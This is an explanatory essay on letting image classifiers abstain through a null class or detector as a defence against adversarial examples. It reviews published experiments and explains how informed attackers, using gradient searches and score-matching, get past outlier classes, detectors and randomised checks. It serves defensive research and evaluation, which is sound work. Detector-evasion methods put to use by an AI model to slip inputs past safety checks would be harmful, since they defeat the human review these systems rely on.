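# Letting a classifier abstain as a defence against adversarial inputs, and the human review it costs

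## What a null class is and how it is judged

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image, one label from a fixed list. Engineers build one by adjusting its parameters until it reproduces the correct labels on a large set of examples, called the training data. A classifier of handwritten digits, for example, receives the brightness of every pixel and returns ten probabilities, one for each digit, that add up to 1. The label is the digit with the highest probability, and that probability is the classifier's confidence.

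This arrangement has no output for an input that is not a digit. The ten probabilities add up to 1 whatever the pixels show, so even a photograph of a shoe is classified as some digit, often with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave 10,000 images of random noise to a neural network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network gave some digit a probability above one half in 98.35 percent of cases, and its average confidence in these errors was 92.8 percent. Nearly half of the errors were classified as a 5, and none as an 8. They attribute this to such networks consisting largely of linear parts, because the output of a linear function becomes more extreme as the input moves away from the training data.

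Goodfellow and colleagues describe the traditional remedy as an extra output for a "rubbish class". This is a null class, which stands for "no decision", so an input assigned to it gets no label. The researchers also found that training could reduce a network's error rate on random noise to zero without harming its accuracy on real digits. But the same network still failed on noise that they had moved one step in a direction chosen to mislead it.

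An adversarial input is one that someone has made or altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the best-known example, the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then shifted the photograph's pixel values by about the smallest step that an eight-bit image can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence.

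Their method, the fast gradient sign method, works out for each pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would increase the classifier's error, and then moves every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction. In symbols, the change is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where x is the image, y its true label, θ the classifier's parameters, J the error that training tries to reduce, and ε the size of the step. No single pixel contributes much, but all of them push the same way. If a linear unit has n inputs with weights of average size m, its output shifts by εmn. That shift grows with the number of pixels, while the change to any one pixel stays at ε.

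The perturbation size ε is the largest change the attacker may make to an image, and its meaning depends on the distance measure. L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, L2 is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and L0 is the number of pixels that differ.

### Three ways to abstain

Abstention, which many researchers call rejection, is any refusal to label an input. A classifier with a rule for abstaining is a selective classifier. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) represent it as a function m(x) that returns either an ordinary class or the symbol ∅, and sort designs by how the part that predicts relates to the part that rejects.

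One design trains the null class as an additional output of the classifier, so a digit classifier has eleven outputs. The model learns prediction and rejection together, which can improve both. However, the designer needs a training procedure made for this purpose and may have to retrain the whole model to change how often it abstains. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) used this design in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*. They called the extra label NULL and trained it on adversarial inputs they had generated.

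A confidence threshold takes much less work to add because the classifier itself doesn't change. The system abstains whenever the highest probability falls below a set value, which the operator can adjust. Some designs replace the probability with another measure of uncertainty, such as disagreement among several classifiers.

The remaining option is a separate detector, a second model that examines each input and accepts or rejects the classifier's answer. An engineer can add one without changing the existing classifier. In the strict form that Hendrickx and colleagues describe, the two models share no information, so the detector cannot take into account where the classifier tends to err.

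A null class and a separate detector present an attacker with nearly the same problem. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) combined an N-class classifier and a detector into one function with N+1 classes, which outputs the extra class exactly when the detector flags the input. They could then attack the two as a single network.

### Why low confidence is a poor alarm

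A confidence threshold suits ambiguous inputs better than novel ones. The survey by Hendrickx and colleagues separates these two reasons to abstain. It calls an input ambiguous if it lies in a region that the model cannot sort reliably, and novel if it is unlike anything in the training data. It places adversarial inputs under novelty. A smudged numeral halfway between a 3 and an 8 is ambiguous, and a classifier will tend to split its probability between the two. An ordinary classifier learns the borders between classes but little about where the training data lie, so its confidence is a useful sign of ambiguity but a very poor sign of novelty.

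Measurements by Goodfellow and colleagues support this. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, their attack caused one network to mislabel 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. With an average that high, at most 24 percent of the wrong labels can have had a confidence below 90 percent, so a threshold set there would have rejected no more than that share. Training the network on adversarial inputs with their correct labels cut the error rate to 17.9 percent, but the remaining errors still had an average confidence of 81.4 percent.

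Relying on disagreement among classifiers looks no safer. On inputs built to fool a deep network, a simple linear model chose the same wrong class as the network in 84.6 percent of the cases where both erred.

An attacker can also set the confidence on purpose. Carlini and Wagner look for an altered image x′ close to the original x that the classifier assigns to a wrong class t of the attacker's choosing. Their search minimises

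‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ),

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the raw score of class i before the classifier turns scores into probabilities, and c balances the two goals. The term on the left keeps the change small. The term on the right goes on rewarding the search until class t leads its nearest rival by the margin κ. With κ = 0 the wrong class barely wins. An attacker who expects a threshold raises κ, usually at the cost of a somewhat larger change to the image.

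One exception shows that this weakness depends on the type of model. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near the examples it has stored. It mislabelled 55.4 percent of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence on those errors was 1.2 percent, against 60.6 percent on clean digits. A confidence threshold would easily separate these errors from the clean digits. However, such networks generalise badly, and when the researchers tried to build deeper versions, every model that resisted the attack had a high error rate even on its training data.

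### What to measure

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system labels. The false refusal rate is the share of unattacked inputs on which it abstains, so on ordinary traffic the two add up to 100 percent. Both are necessary because designers can raise accuracy on the labelled inputs almost as much as they like by labelling only the easiest ones. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes a contest in which models must tell birds from bicycles. A model may abstain on any image that an attacker submits, but to stop it from labelling only easy images, the rules let it abstain on no more than 20 percent of a designated eligibility set.

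Neither figure tells how the system fares under attack. For that Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines the robust risk with detection. Let f be the system, x an unaltered input with true label y, x̂ any version of x within distance ε, and ⊥ the decision to abstain. Then

R(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ].

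The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over inputs as they naturally occur. The robust risk with detection is therefore the share of inputs for which the system either fails to label the clean version correctly or gives a wrong label to at least one version that the attacker is allowed to make. Abstaining on an altered input counts as a success, but abstaining on a clean one counts as an error. A system that rejects everything therefore has a risk of 1, even though no attacker can make it give a wrong label.

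Four invented systems, each tried on 1,000 images, show how the measures divide the work.

| System | Clean image gets a wrong label | Clean image refused | Clean image right, but some altered version gets a wrong label | Coverage of clean images | False refusal rate | Robust risk with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels everything | 30 | 0 | 870 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
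| Abstains rarely | 20 | 50 | 130 | 95% | 5% | 20% |
| Abstains often | 20 | 180 | 0 | 82% | 18% | 20% |

The two systems in the lower rows have the same robust risk. One abstains often, so it sends reviewers more than three times as many legitimate images as the other, but no attack on it succeeds. Which system is better depends on the cost of a review and the harm from a wrong label, which robust risk does not take into account.

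The figure also leaves out attacks meant to make the system abstain, whether to deny service or to keep reviewers busy. Abstaining on an altered input carries no penalty, so a system that correctly labels the original photograph and abstains on every altered copy, however slight the alteration, gets a perfect score on that photograph. Attackers who ignore the distance limit and submit something else entirely are not counted either. The bird-or-bicycle contest drops that limit and accepts any picture that unambiguously shows a bird or a bicycle.

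Many papers on detectors report several error rates separately, and Tramèr gives a rule for combining them. The robust risk with detection is at most the sum of the false refusal rate, the share of attacks that the detector misses, and the classifier's ordinary error rate. He applies the rule to a detector for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, that was reported to miss at most 19 percent of attacks. With a false refusal rate of up to 20 percent and an ordinary error rate of 5 percent, the bound is 44 percent. This bound is pessimistic because it counts an image twice if the classifier mislabels it and the detector also refuses it. Some papers give only a single summary score for the detector, which is not enough to calculate a useful bound.

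### What the attacker knows

Robust risk is defined by the worst alteration in the permitted range, but an experimenter can report only the worst one she found. How hard she looked depends largely on how much she let her attacker know. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases.

The unaware attacker does not know that a defence exists and builds adversarial inputs against the undefended classifier. The informed attacker knows the defence, including its parameters, and searches for an input that gets past both the classifier and the abstention rule. A third attacker knows the defender's method and training procedure, but not the finished parameters or the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute in the same way on similar data, use full knowledge of the substitute to attack it, and try the resulting inputs on the real system. This often works because an input that misleads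 one classifier tends to mislead others that learned the same task, which researchers call transferability.

The three attackers are ordered by how much they know about the defence. A defence that fails against the unaware attacker will also fail against the other two, and one that stops the informed attacker will stop all three. The middle attacker is therefore worth testing only when the defence stops the unaware attacker but not the informed one.

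Hosseini and colleagues consider only attackers who do not have the classifier's parameters. They argue that this is realistic when a company runs the classifier as an online service, where an outsider can at most send inputs and read the labels. This is true of many services, but a good result in their setting does not show whether the defence works against an attacker who knows the parameters, which can leak or be public from the start.

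### The case for handing the input to a person

Hosseini and colleagues proposed rejecting altered inputs, whereas most earlier defences had tried to recover the correct label. After a rejection, the system can take another measurement or ask a human expert to inspect the input. They reason that discarding an input may do little harm, while acting on a wrong label may do serious harm. In medical diagnosis, a rejected sample means further tests, which they consider far more acceptable than a decision based on data that someone may have altered. In a self-driving car, a classifier that flags an untrusted view of the road can alert the human driver to take over.

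Passing doubtful cases to people was already common practice, but it was usually triggered by low confidence, and an attacker can make a classifier confident in a wrong answer. The null class was meant to be a better trigger. Human review also suits adversarial examples as Hosseini and colleagues define them, which are inputs that the classifier gets wrong but a person gets right.

The trade-off is plausible, but it suits one of the two examples better than the other. A laboratory can usually wait for another test, whereas a driver who has been looking elsewhere may have only a second or two to react. The small burden also recurs with every refusal. A service that handles a million inputs a day with a false refusal rate of 1 percent sends 10,000 legitimate inputs to human review every day, even without an attack. Hosseini and colleagues quantify neither side of the trade-off when they make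 this argument, but later work on the cost of reviewers does. The trade-off also depends on hostile inputs landing in the null class, since reviewers never see the ones that get an ordinary label.

To judge a null class, we need to know whether abstention stops attackers, including those who plan for it. We also need to know how many legitimate inputs the system must refuse, and how much human review somebody must pay for, to get whatever protection it gives.

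## Experiments that train a null class, and attacks on them

A null class needs training examples like any other class, but there is no natural collection of inputs that a digit classifier should refuse. Designers have to produce these examples themselves, usually by attacking their own classifier, and the examples they choose largely determine which inputs the null class will catch.

### A NULL probability that grows with the perturbation

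Hosseini and colleagues wanted to stop transferred attacks, which an outsider builds on a substitute classifier. They regard such an input as a noisy version of one built for the real classifier. Ordinary classifiers usually give a noisy copy the same label as the original, so they misclassify the transferred input too. Hosseini and colleagues propose training the classifier to assign less probability to the true label the more an image has been altered, and to move the lost probability to NULL instead of to a wrong class. They don't take the simpler approach of sending every altered image to NULL, because ordinary test images also differ a little from the training images and a classifier trained that way would do poorly on them.

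The procedure starts by training the network for one pass through the clean images, because attacks on a network whose parameters are still random do not resemble attacks on a trained one.

The researchers next determine how much probability to give NULL. They attack the partly trained network on held-out validation images, changing one pixel at a time until the label changes, and each time choosing the pixel expected to increase the classifier's error most. If a fraction p of the attacks succeed by changing less than a share ε of the pixels, then any image with a share ε of its pixels changed gets a NULL probability of p. For example, if 60 percent of the attacks succeed before changing 5 percent of the pixels, an image with 5 percent of its pixels changed gets a NULL probability of 0.6. The researchers compute this function from ε to p once and use it for the rest of the training, although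 the network keeps changing.

The remaining 200 passes mix clean and altered images in equal parts. To alter an image, the program picks a number of pixels at random, up to the number at which the NULL probability reaches 1. It then changes those pixels to push the network towards equal probabilities for all the ordinary classes and zero probability for NULL. This training attack aims away from NULL, as an informed attacker would, but it is weak because the program calculates the direction only once per image.

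The network then learns to answer the altered image with a particular set of probabilities. For a clean image, the target gives the true label a probability q somewhat below 1 and divides the rest equally among the other ordinary classes, a technique known as label smoothing. For an altered image with NULL probability p, in a task with K ordinary classes, the target is

- q(1 − p) for the true label,
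- p for NULL,
- (1 − q)(1 − p) / (K − 1) for each of the other classes.

With ten digits, q = 0.9 and p = 0.6, the true label gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, NULL gets 0.6, and each of the nine other digits gets 0.1 × 0.4 / 9, or about 0.0044. NULL has the highest probability, so the network should reject this image. NULL has the highest target probability whenever p exceeds q/(1 + q), which is about 0.47 when q is 0.9. Below that point, the network learns to keep the true label.

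The extra class changed accuracy little. On MNIST the network labelled 99.46 percent of the test digits correctly, against 99.35 percent for an ordinary network of the same structure. On GTSRB, a German collection of 43 kinds of traffic sign, it labelled 97.37 percent correctly, against 97.77 percent for the ordinary network. Hosseini and colleagues give no separate false refusal rate, although they criticise an earlier paper on detectors for leaving it out. But a clean image classified as NULL counts as an error, so the network can have refused at most 0.54 percent of the digits (54 of 10,000) and 2.63 percent of the signs (about 332 of 12,630).

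The researchers simulated an outside attacker with 100 labelled digits for training a substitute model and 50 more for checking it. Against the ordinary network, 66 percent of the attacks that aimed at a chosen wrong digit transferred when the perturbation was 10 percent of the possible maximum, and 78 percent when it was 20 percent. Against the network with the NULL class, no attack on MNIST transferred. On traffic signs, the rate was near zero for attacks that changed a few pixels a lot, the kind used in training, and below 10 percent for attacks that changed every pixel a little. The attacks that succeeded used moderate perturbations. The network mostly gave slightly altered signs their true label and assigned heavily altered ones to NULL, but it sometimes chose a wrong sign for those in between.

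The researchers also let the outsider query the real classifier while training the substitute. This hardly helped, because the classifier labelled most of the queries NULL, which revealed little about the boundaries between the ordinary classes.

That is a real advantage for an online service, but the attackers in this test were weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues warn in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so their failure is poor evidence of a strong defence. An outsider who can query the service also doesn't need a substitute model, because some attacks work directly on the real classifier and use only the labels it returns. Hosseini and colleagues did not try such an attack, though Tramèr and colleagues note that these can do as well as attacks with full access to the parameters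 if run long enough.

### Filling the empty space between the digits

Hosseini and colleagues give a broader reason why a null class should help. Training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, yet an ordinary classifier has to assign every point in that space to one of its classes. A classifier with a null class could assign the rest of the space to that class.

Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces*, starts with a toy model in which an image has only three pixels. Each possible image is a point in a cube, with one axis for the brightness of each pixel, and a classifier divides the cube among its classes. Without a null class, every part of the cube belongs to some ordinary class, even if no training example lies near it. Adding a null class lets the ordinary classes shrink to regions around their own examples.

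The space of real images is much harder to fill with null examples than a cube. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so even if each could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. A designer can therefore only sample the empty space and hope that the network generalises from the samples. For handwritten digits, Roos made null images by several methods and compared the models he trained with them.

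The best models almost never gave an adversarial image a wrong digit, and they remained highly accurate on unaltered images. They avoided errors by assigning nearly all the adversarial images to the null class, although a person would still read them correctly. Robust risk with detection does not penalise these refusals, but a reviewer would have to read each refused image, which would be unnecessary if the classifier recovered the right digit.

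Roos built all his attacks with the fast gradient sign method on the undefended model. His results therefore apply to an attacker who is unaware of the defence and takes a single step in a direction computed for a different network. Such a test can show that these steps lead to inputs that the classifier assigns to the null class. The design was meant to make the boundaries of the digit classes tight in every direction, but the test cannot show that it did, because nobody searched the other directions.

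### An outlier class under direct attack

An earlier experiment did attack the network that contained the extra class. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) found that a statistical test could tell a batch of adversarial inputs from ordinary data, usually with 50 to 100 inputs in the batch. Such a test can show that an attack is under way but cannot identify the individual adversarial inputs, so they added an "outlier" class to do that. They trained an ordinary network, generated adversarial inputs for it, and then trained a new network on a mixture of two-thirds clean and one-third adversarial inputs, labelling all the adversarial ones as outliers. Unlike the NULL label of Hosseini and colleagues, the outlier label does not depend on the amount of perturbation.

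They used two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA). JSMA repeatedly finds the pixel that will most move the image towards a particular wrong class, so it alters fewer pixels than the first attack but takes more computation. In this experiment, they always targeted JSMA at the strongest ordinary class, never the outlier class.

On MNIST, the outlier class caught at least 99.78 percent of the fast gradient sign images at every perturbation size of 0.2 or more. It caught 83.76 percent of the JSMA images, and the network labelled nearly all the rest as the wrong digit. The network refused 0.5 percent of clean digits, and its accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2 percent to between 98.0 and 98.8 percent. When the researchers trained the class on JSMA images, many clean digits that the network would otherwise have mislabelled went to the outlier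 class instead. Grosse and colleagues suggest that an expert could inspect such refusals and relabel the images or drop them from the training data.

A class trained on one attack did not necessarily catch another. Training on JSMA images also protected the network against the fast gradient sign method, with an error rate below 3 percent at perturbation sizes of 0.275 and above, but 20.8 percent at 0.1. Training only on fast gradient sign images gave little protection against JSMA. That network detected 9.63 percent of JSMA images and mislabelled the rest. A plausible explanation is that the network had learned to recognise the output of one particular algorithm.

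Their results on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps that a classifier labels as malware or harmless, already depended heavily on the attacker's knowledge. An attacker who built JSMA inputs on a substitute model without an outlier class got 0.8 percent of them mislabelled. With a substitute that had an outlier class, the share rose to 35.8 percent. An attacker with direct access to the defended network nearly always succeeded, about as often as against an undefended one, but had to change an average of 5.8 of an app's 955 features instead of 2.3. These attacks could change any feature, even if the app would no longer run afterwards, so a real attacker would have less freedom.

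Grosse and colleagues tested against attackers who had the defended network's parameters, which few designers did at the time. However, the attacks they used do little searching. They concede in a footnote that the outlier class is vulnerable to attacks based on optimisation, which take more computation.

### The same class against a stronger search

That footnote refers to Carlini and Wagner, who rebuilt the outlier class and trained it on images from their own attack, which was stronger than the one the class's designers had used.

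The null class worked very well against an attacker who did not know about it. The researchers ran their attack on the undefended network and passed the resulting digits to the defended one, which classified 98.5 percent of them as adversarial. It labelled about half of the rest correctly, so fewer than one attack in a hundred made it output a wrong digit.

Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the defended network, and it succeeded every time. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, since it can keep changing the image until it works. The success rate is therefore a poor measure of the defence, and the size of the change the attack needed is a better one. The average L2 distance between the original and the altered digit was 2.05 for the undefended network and 2.26 for the defended one, so the outlier class made the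 attacker's changes about 10 percent larger.

The outlier class added little protection even when the attacker did not know the network's parameters. Carlini and Wagner split the training images into halves, trained one defended network on each, and attacked the second with images built using the first. The attack succeeded 98 percent of the time, with an average distance of 5.3. Without an outlier class, the success rate was also 98 percent and the average distance was 5.1. Hiding the parameters therefore more than doubled the change an attacker needed, from 2.05 to 5.1, while the outlier class added only another 4 percent.

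The secrecy has some value. In another experiment on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner observed that people begin to notice the tampering at a distance of about 3.8, so changes of 5.1 or 5.3 would probably be visible. This visibility helps little, because nobody looks at inputs the classifier accepts. Carlini and Wagner's attacker also had half of the training images, far more than the 100 digits that Hosseini and colleagues allowed theirs. The two results are compatible, but they do not show how quickly the protection disappears as an attacker collects more data.

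The null class did badly on photographs, even against attackers who didn't know about it. On CIFAR-10, detecting 70 percent of their attacks meant also refusing 40 percent of legitimate photographs and sending them to reviewers. An attacker who knew about the class had to enlarge the changes by less than 5 percent to evade it. Grosse and colleagues had never claimed that their method worked on CIFAR-10.

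Tampering may be unusually easy to detect on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner examined a different detector that worked on MNIST and traced its success to the pixels around the edge of the image. These are almost always black in real MNIST digits, but typical attacks brighten them slightly. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the same method found no difference between clean and altered ones. A null class could learn the same cue during training, and an attacker who knew about it would leave the border unchanged.

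### Why the search goes around the null class

An extra class changes the attacker's problem very little. Suppose a classifier has N ordinary classes and a null class with the number N+1, and let Z(x′)ᵢ be the raw score of class i for the altered image x′. The attacker succeeds if some wrong class t satisfies

Z(x′)ₜ > Z(x′)ᵢ for every i ≠ t, including i = N+1.

Adding the null class increases the number of rivals the target class must outscore from N − 1 to N. Carlini and Wagner's search already compares the target with its strongest rival, so they could run it unchanged on the new network.

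In an invented example, a network gives a clean picture of a 3 raw scores of 12 for "3", 7 for "8" and 4 for null. An unaware attacker alters the picture until an undefended network classifies it as an 8. On the defended network, the altered picture scores 6 for "3", 9 for "8" and 15 for null, so the system abstains. An informed attacker sees that null leads "8" by 6 points. Because she has the parameters, she can calculate how each pixel affects the null score, just as she can for any digit. She changes the pixels that lower it and leaves the others as they are. After further steps, the scores are 8 for "3", 10 for "8" and 9 for null. The system now labels the picture as an 8 and does not send it to a reviewer.

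The null class could stop this search only if no image within the permitted distance gave a wrong digit the highest score. Training on a fixed set of adversarial images does not ensure that, because the designers computed those images for the old network, and the new one has different decision boundaries and weak points. Each training image also contributes only one or a few null examples, while there are vastly more ways to alter it slightly. The detection rate of 98.5 percent shows only that the network generalises from these examples to further images that the same attack would produce on the old network.

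Results with unaware attackers look so good because attacks on one network leave traces that another network can learn to recognise. The designers of null classes hoped that every misleading image would carry such a trace. Carlini and Wagner conclude that no known property separates all adversarial images from ordinary ones.

A separate detector fails for the same reason. Let Z_F be the raw scores of the classifier and Z_D the score of the detector, which is positive when the detector flags an image. Carlini and Wagner leave the N ordinary scores as they are and give the extra class the score

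(Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ.

As long as the highest ordinary score is positive, the extra class has the top score exactly when the detector flags the input. The usual search for adversarial inputs then also works on the classifier and detector combined.

### The gap between unaware and informed attackers

Carlini and Wagner ran the same two tests on several other abstention rules. The table compares four of them. The undefended network in the first two rows and the MNIST part of the last row is the one with an average distance of 2.05.

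| Rule for abstaining | Images | Unaware attacker: share detected | Informed attacker: success | Average L2 distance, undefended to defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class | MNIST | 98.5% | 100% | 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Separate detector that sees the image | MNIST | 98% | 100% | 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Detector attached to the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false refusals | evades both classifier and detector | 0.169 to 0.227 |
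| Disagreement among randomised copies of the network | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 75% and 95% | 98% | 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST; about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10 |

The detector in the third row caught 99 percent of attacks made with the fast gradient sign method or JSMA. Its detection rate fell to 81 percent when the attacker used the stronger search but still did not know about the defence. Part of the gap therefore comes from the stronger attack and part from the attacker's knowledge of the defence. A designer who tests only with quick attacks will miss both effects.

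The rule in the last row resisted attack best. It runs the classifier 30 times, each time with a random selection of its internal units switched off, and abstains if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it by adding an extra class for the alarm, as they had done with the detectors, but the rule still caught 60 percent of their images. They found that their search coped badly with the way the alarm score varied, so they wrote a new objective that required an image to fool many randomised copies of the network at once. This succeeded 98 percent of the time. The changes to the images had to be much larger than for an undefended network, but on CIFAR-10 they were still invisible.

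A failed attack may only mean that the attacker chose the wrong objective. Carlini and Wagner advise designers to show that a strong attack fails even when it targets the defence directly, to test on more than MNIST, and to report the share of attacks a detector catches at a false refusal rate of 1 percent. Neither Roos's tests nor those of Hosseini and colleagues meet the first recommendation.

Tests in which the attacker is unaware of the null class are still modestly useful. Someone who runs ready-made attack software against a service may never learn that it has a null class, and the class will probably catch much of what they send. Tramèr and colleagues accept such tests as a sanity check but recommend putting them in an appendix, because defending against a naive attacker is not hard. One defence in their study does not abstain, but averages a classifier's answers over mixtures of the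 input with other images. Its reported accuracy was 63.4 percent under attack by someone unaware of the defence. When Tramèr and colleagues included the mixing step in the attack, accuracy fell to 43.9 percent, close to the 42.5 percent of the same model without the defence.

### Later re-tests of detectors

Designers took up the advice to test against informed attackers. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences that came with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then selected thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and cut the performance of each far below the reported level. All but one of the teams behind these defences replied and agreed that the attacks worked. The detectors described here flag altered inputs, as a null class does, but none of them is a null class.

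One of them assumes that adversarial images are fragile. It adds random noise to an image and abstains if the raw scores shift too much towards another class. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4 percent of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that common attacks stop either just across the border of the wrong class, where noise easily moves the image back across, or so deep inside it that the classifier is suspiciously confident. They therefore took an ordinary photograph from another class and searched for an altered image whose raw scores matched the photograph's. The detector caught 17 percent of these images, and a version with ten sources of noise caught 10 percent. When they also averaged over the noise during the search, it caught none, so it refused legitimate photographs more often than attacks.

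This method should be just as effective against a null class. If an altered 3 has the same raw scores as a genuine 8, including the score for null, no rule that uses only the scores can separate them. The attacker must still reach those scores within the permitted distance, which Tramèr and colleagues note is hard on classifiers trained on strong attacks.

The pattern also extends to speech recognition. Another detector transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. Tramèr and colleagues produced recordings that gave the transcript they wanted and passed this check every time. Passing the check raised the median change to the sound wave from 41 to 46 units, on a scale of 65,536. This increase of about 12 percent is close to the 10 percent that the outlier class had added for digits.

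The image experiments with null classes described here all used pictures of at most 32 by 32 pixels. Current systems accept much larger images, often together with text. For these systems, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises defences in general and reports that none is robust in practice, provably guaranteed and able to scale to large models. It describes the same cycle of proposed defences broken by adaptive attacks. It says that training on adversarial inputs has remained empirically robust, though it lowers accuracy and scales poorly.

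One of the thirteen defences from 2020 used that approach for abstention. It gives every class its own detector, trained on attacks against that detector. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defence to withstand attack. Its designers had tested it with an attack that raised the scores of the detectors for all the incorrect classes, but an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the label the classifier outputs. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted that detector, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 30 percent to 11 percent, at a false refusal rate of 5 percent.

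## Experiments that train the abstention rule against informed attackers

Grosse and colleagues made the training examples for their outlier class once, by attacking a network that they then replaced. Adversarial training repeats the attack throughout training. At every step, the program searches for the permitted alteration of each training image that the current network handles worst, and then adjusts the network to label that altered image correctly. In symbols, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise

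E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of J(θ, x̂, y) ].

The usual way to search for x̂ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in the direction that increases the error J. If a step takes the image beyond the distance ε, PGD moves it back within that distance before the next step.

If the network may also abstain, training has to reward it for either labelling the altered image correctly or abstaining, and the search has to look for images that it mislabels without abstaining. The designer must also decide how heavily to penalise abstention, and published methods differ a good deal on this.

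### Abstaining near the border

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, count abstaining as an error on a clean input but not on an altered one. Their natural error R_nat is the share of clean inputs that the classifier mislabels or abstains on. Their adversarial error R_adv is the share of inputs for which the classifier mislabels some permitted alteration. They try to minimise R_nat + λ·R_adv, where a larger λ produces a more cautious classifier.

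They begin with a simple rule that can be added to any adversarially trained classifier. Let γ(x) be the distance from an input x to the nearest point where the classifier changes its label. The system abstains whenever γ(x) is at most some threshold γ*. An attacker then has to push an image across the border and a further γ* beyond it, so a correctly labelled image that lies at least ε − γ* from the border is safe. In return, the system refuses every clean image that lies within γ* of the border. If F(r) is the share of clean inputs that the classifier mislabels or that lie within r of the border, then

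R_nat = F(γ*) and R_adv ≤ F(ε − γ*).

On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, adversarial training without abstention had a natural error of 22.9 percent and an adversarial error of 50.9 percent. With γ* = 4/255, the natural error rose to 37.1 percent and the adversarial error fell to 29.2 percent. Since γ* is half of ε, both formulas refer to the same images, those that are mislabelled or lie within 4/255 of the border. With exact distances, the robust risk with detection would therefore be about 37 percent, compared with 50.9 percent without abstention. Tramèr uses the same construction in a proof that links detection to classification.

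However, calculating the exact distance to a deep network's decision boundary is infeasible, so the system attacks every incoming image itself and abstains if the attack changes the label within γ*. This takes much more computation than ordinary classification, and a weak attack will miss some boundaries.

### Learning where to abstain

Laidlaw and Feizi's main method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), trains a null class together with the ordinary classes. Let p_y be the probability that the network gives to the true label and p_a the probability that it gives to the null class. For a clean image x and an altered version x̂, the training loss is

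−log p_y(x) + λ · ℓ(x̂, y),

plus a small term that discourages the scores from changing sharply with the input. The researchers tried two forms of ℓ:

- ℓ₁ = −log( p_y(x̂) + p_a(x̂) )
- ℓ₂ = log p_y(x̂) · log p_a(x̂)

Both losses, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, are close to zero when either the true label or the null class has a probability near 1. For example, suppose the network gives an altered image a probability of 0.05 for the true label, 0.90 for the null class and 0.05 for a wrong label. Then ℓ₁ is 0.05 and ℓ₂ is 0.32. If the null class and the wrong label swap probabilities, ℓ₁ rises to 2.3 and ℓ₂ to 9.0.

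The attack used in training has to avoid both acceptable answers, the true class and the null class. One version raises the score of the strongest wrong class relative to the higher of their two scores, and tends to find errors in narrow gaps between the true class's region and the null region. Another version ignores the null class at first and gradually takes it into account, which helps it find errors on the far side of the null region. A network trained against one version was usually weak against the other, so the program picks one at random during training.

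For the final test, Laidlaw and Feizi ran six attacks that took the null class into account and counted an image as an error if any succeeded. The table shows some of the networks trained with ℓ₂ on CIFAR-10.

| System | Clean photographs labelled correctly | False refusal rate | Clean photographs mislabelled | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no abstention | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
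| CARL, λ = 1/4 | 76.6% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 49.3% |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| Border rule, γ* = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| Border rule, γ* = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |

With λ = 1/4, the network refuses one clean photograph in six. It mislabels far fewer clean photographs than a network that uses adversarial training alone, and labels almost as many correctly. But the null class hardly hinders the attacker, who still succeeds on about half of the photographs. To cut that share to 28 percent, the network had to refuse a third of all clean photographs.

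CARL did only slightly better than the border rule, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to CARL, which faced six attacks while the border rule faced one. CARL is also faster, because it classifies an image in a single pass.

These figures do not show whether CARL has a lower robust risk than adversarial training without abstention. CARL's robust risk depends on how many of the clean photographs it refuses are also vulnerable to attack, which Laidlaw and Feizi do not report. For λ = 1/2, the robust risk with detection could be between 35.6 and 62.5 percent. The network that never abstains has a robust risk of 50.9 percent, which is within that range.

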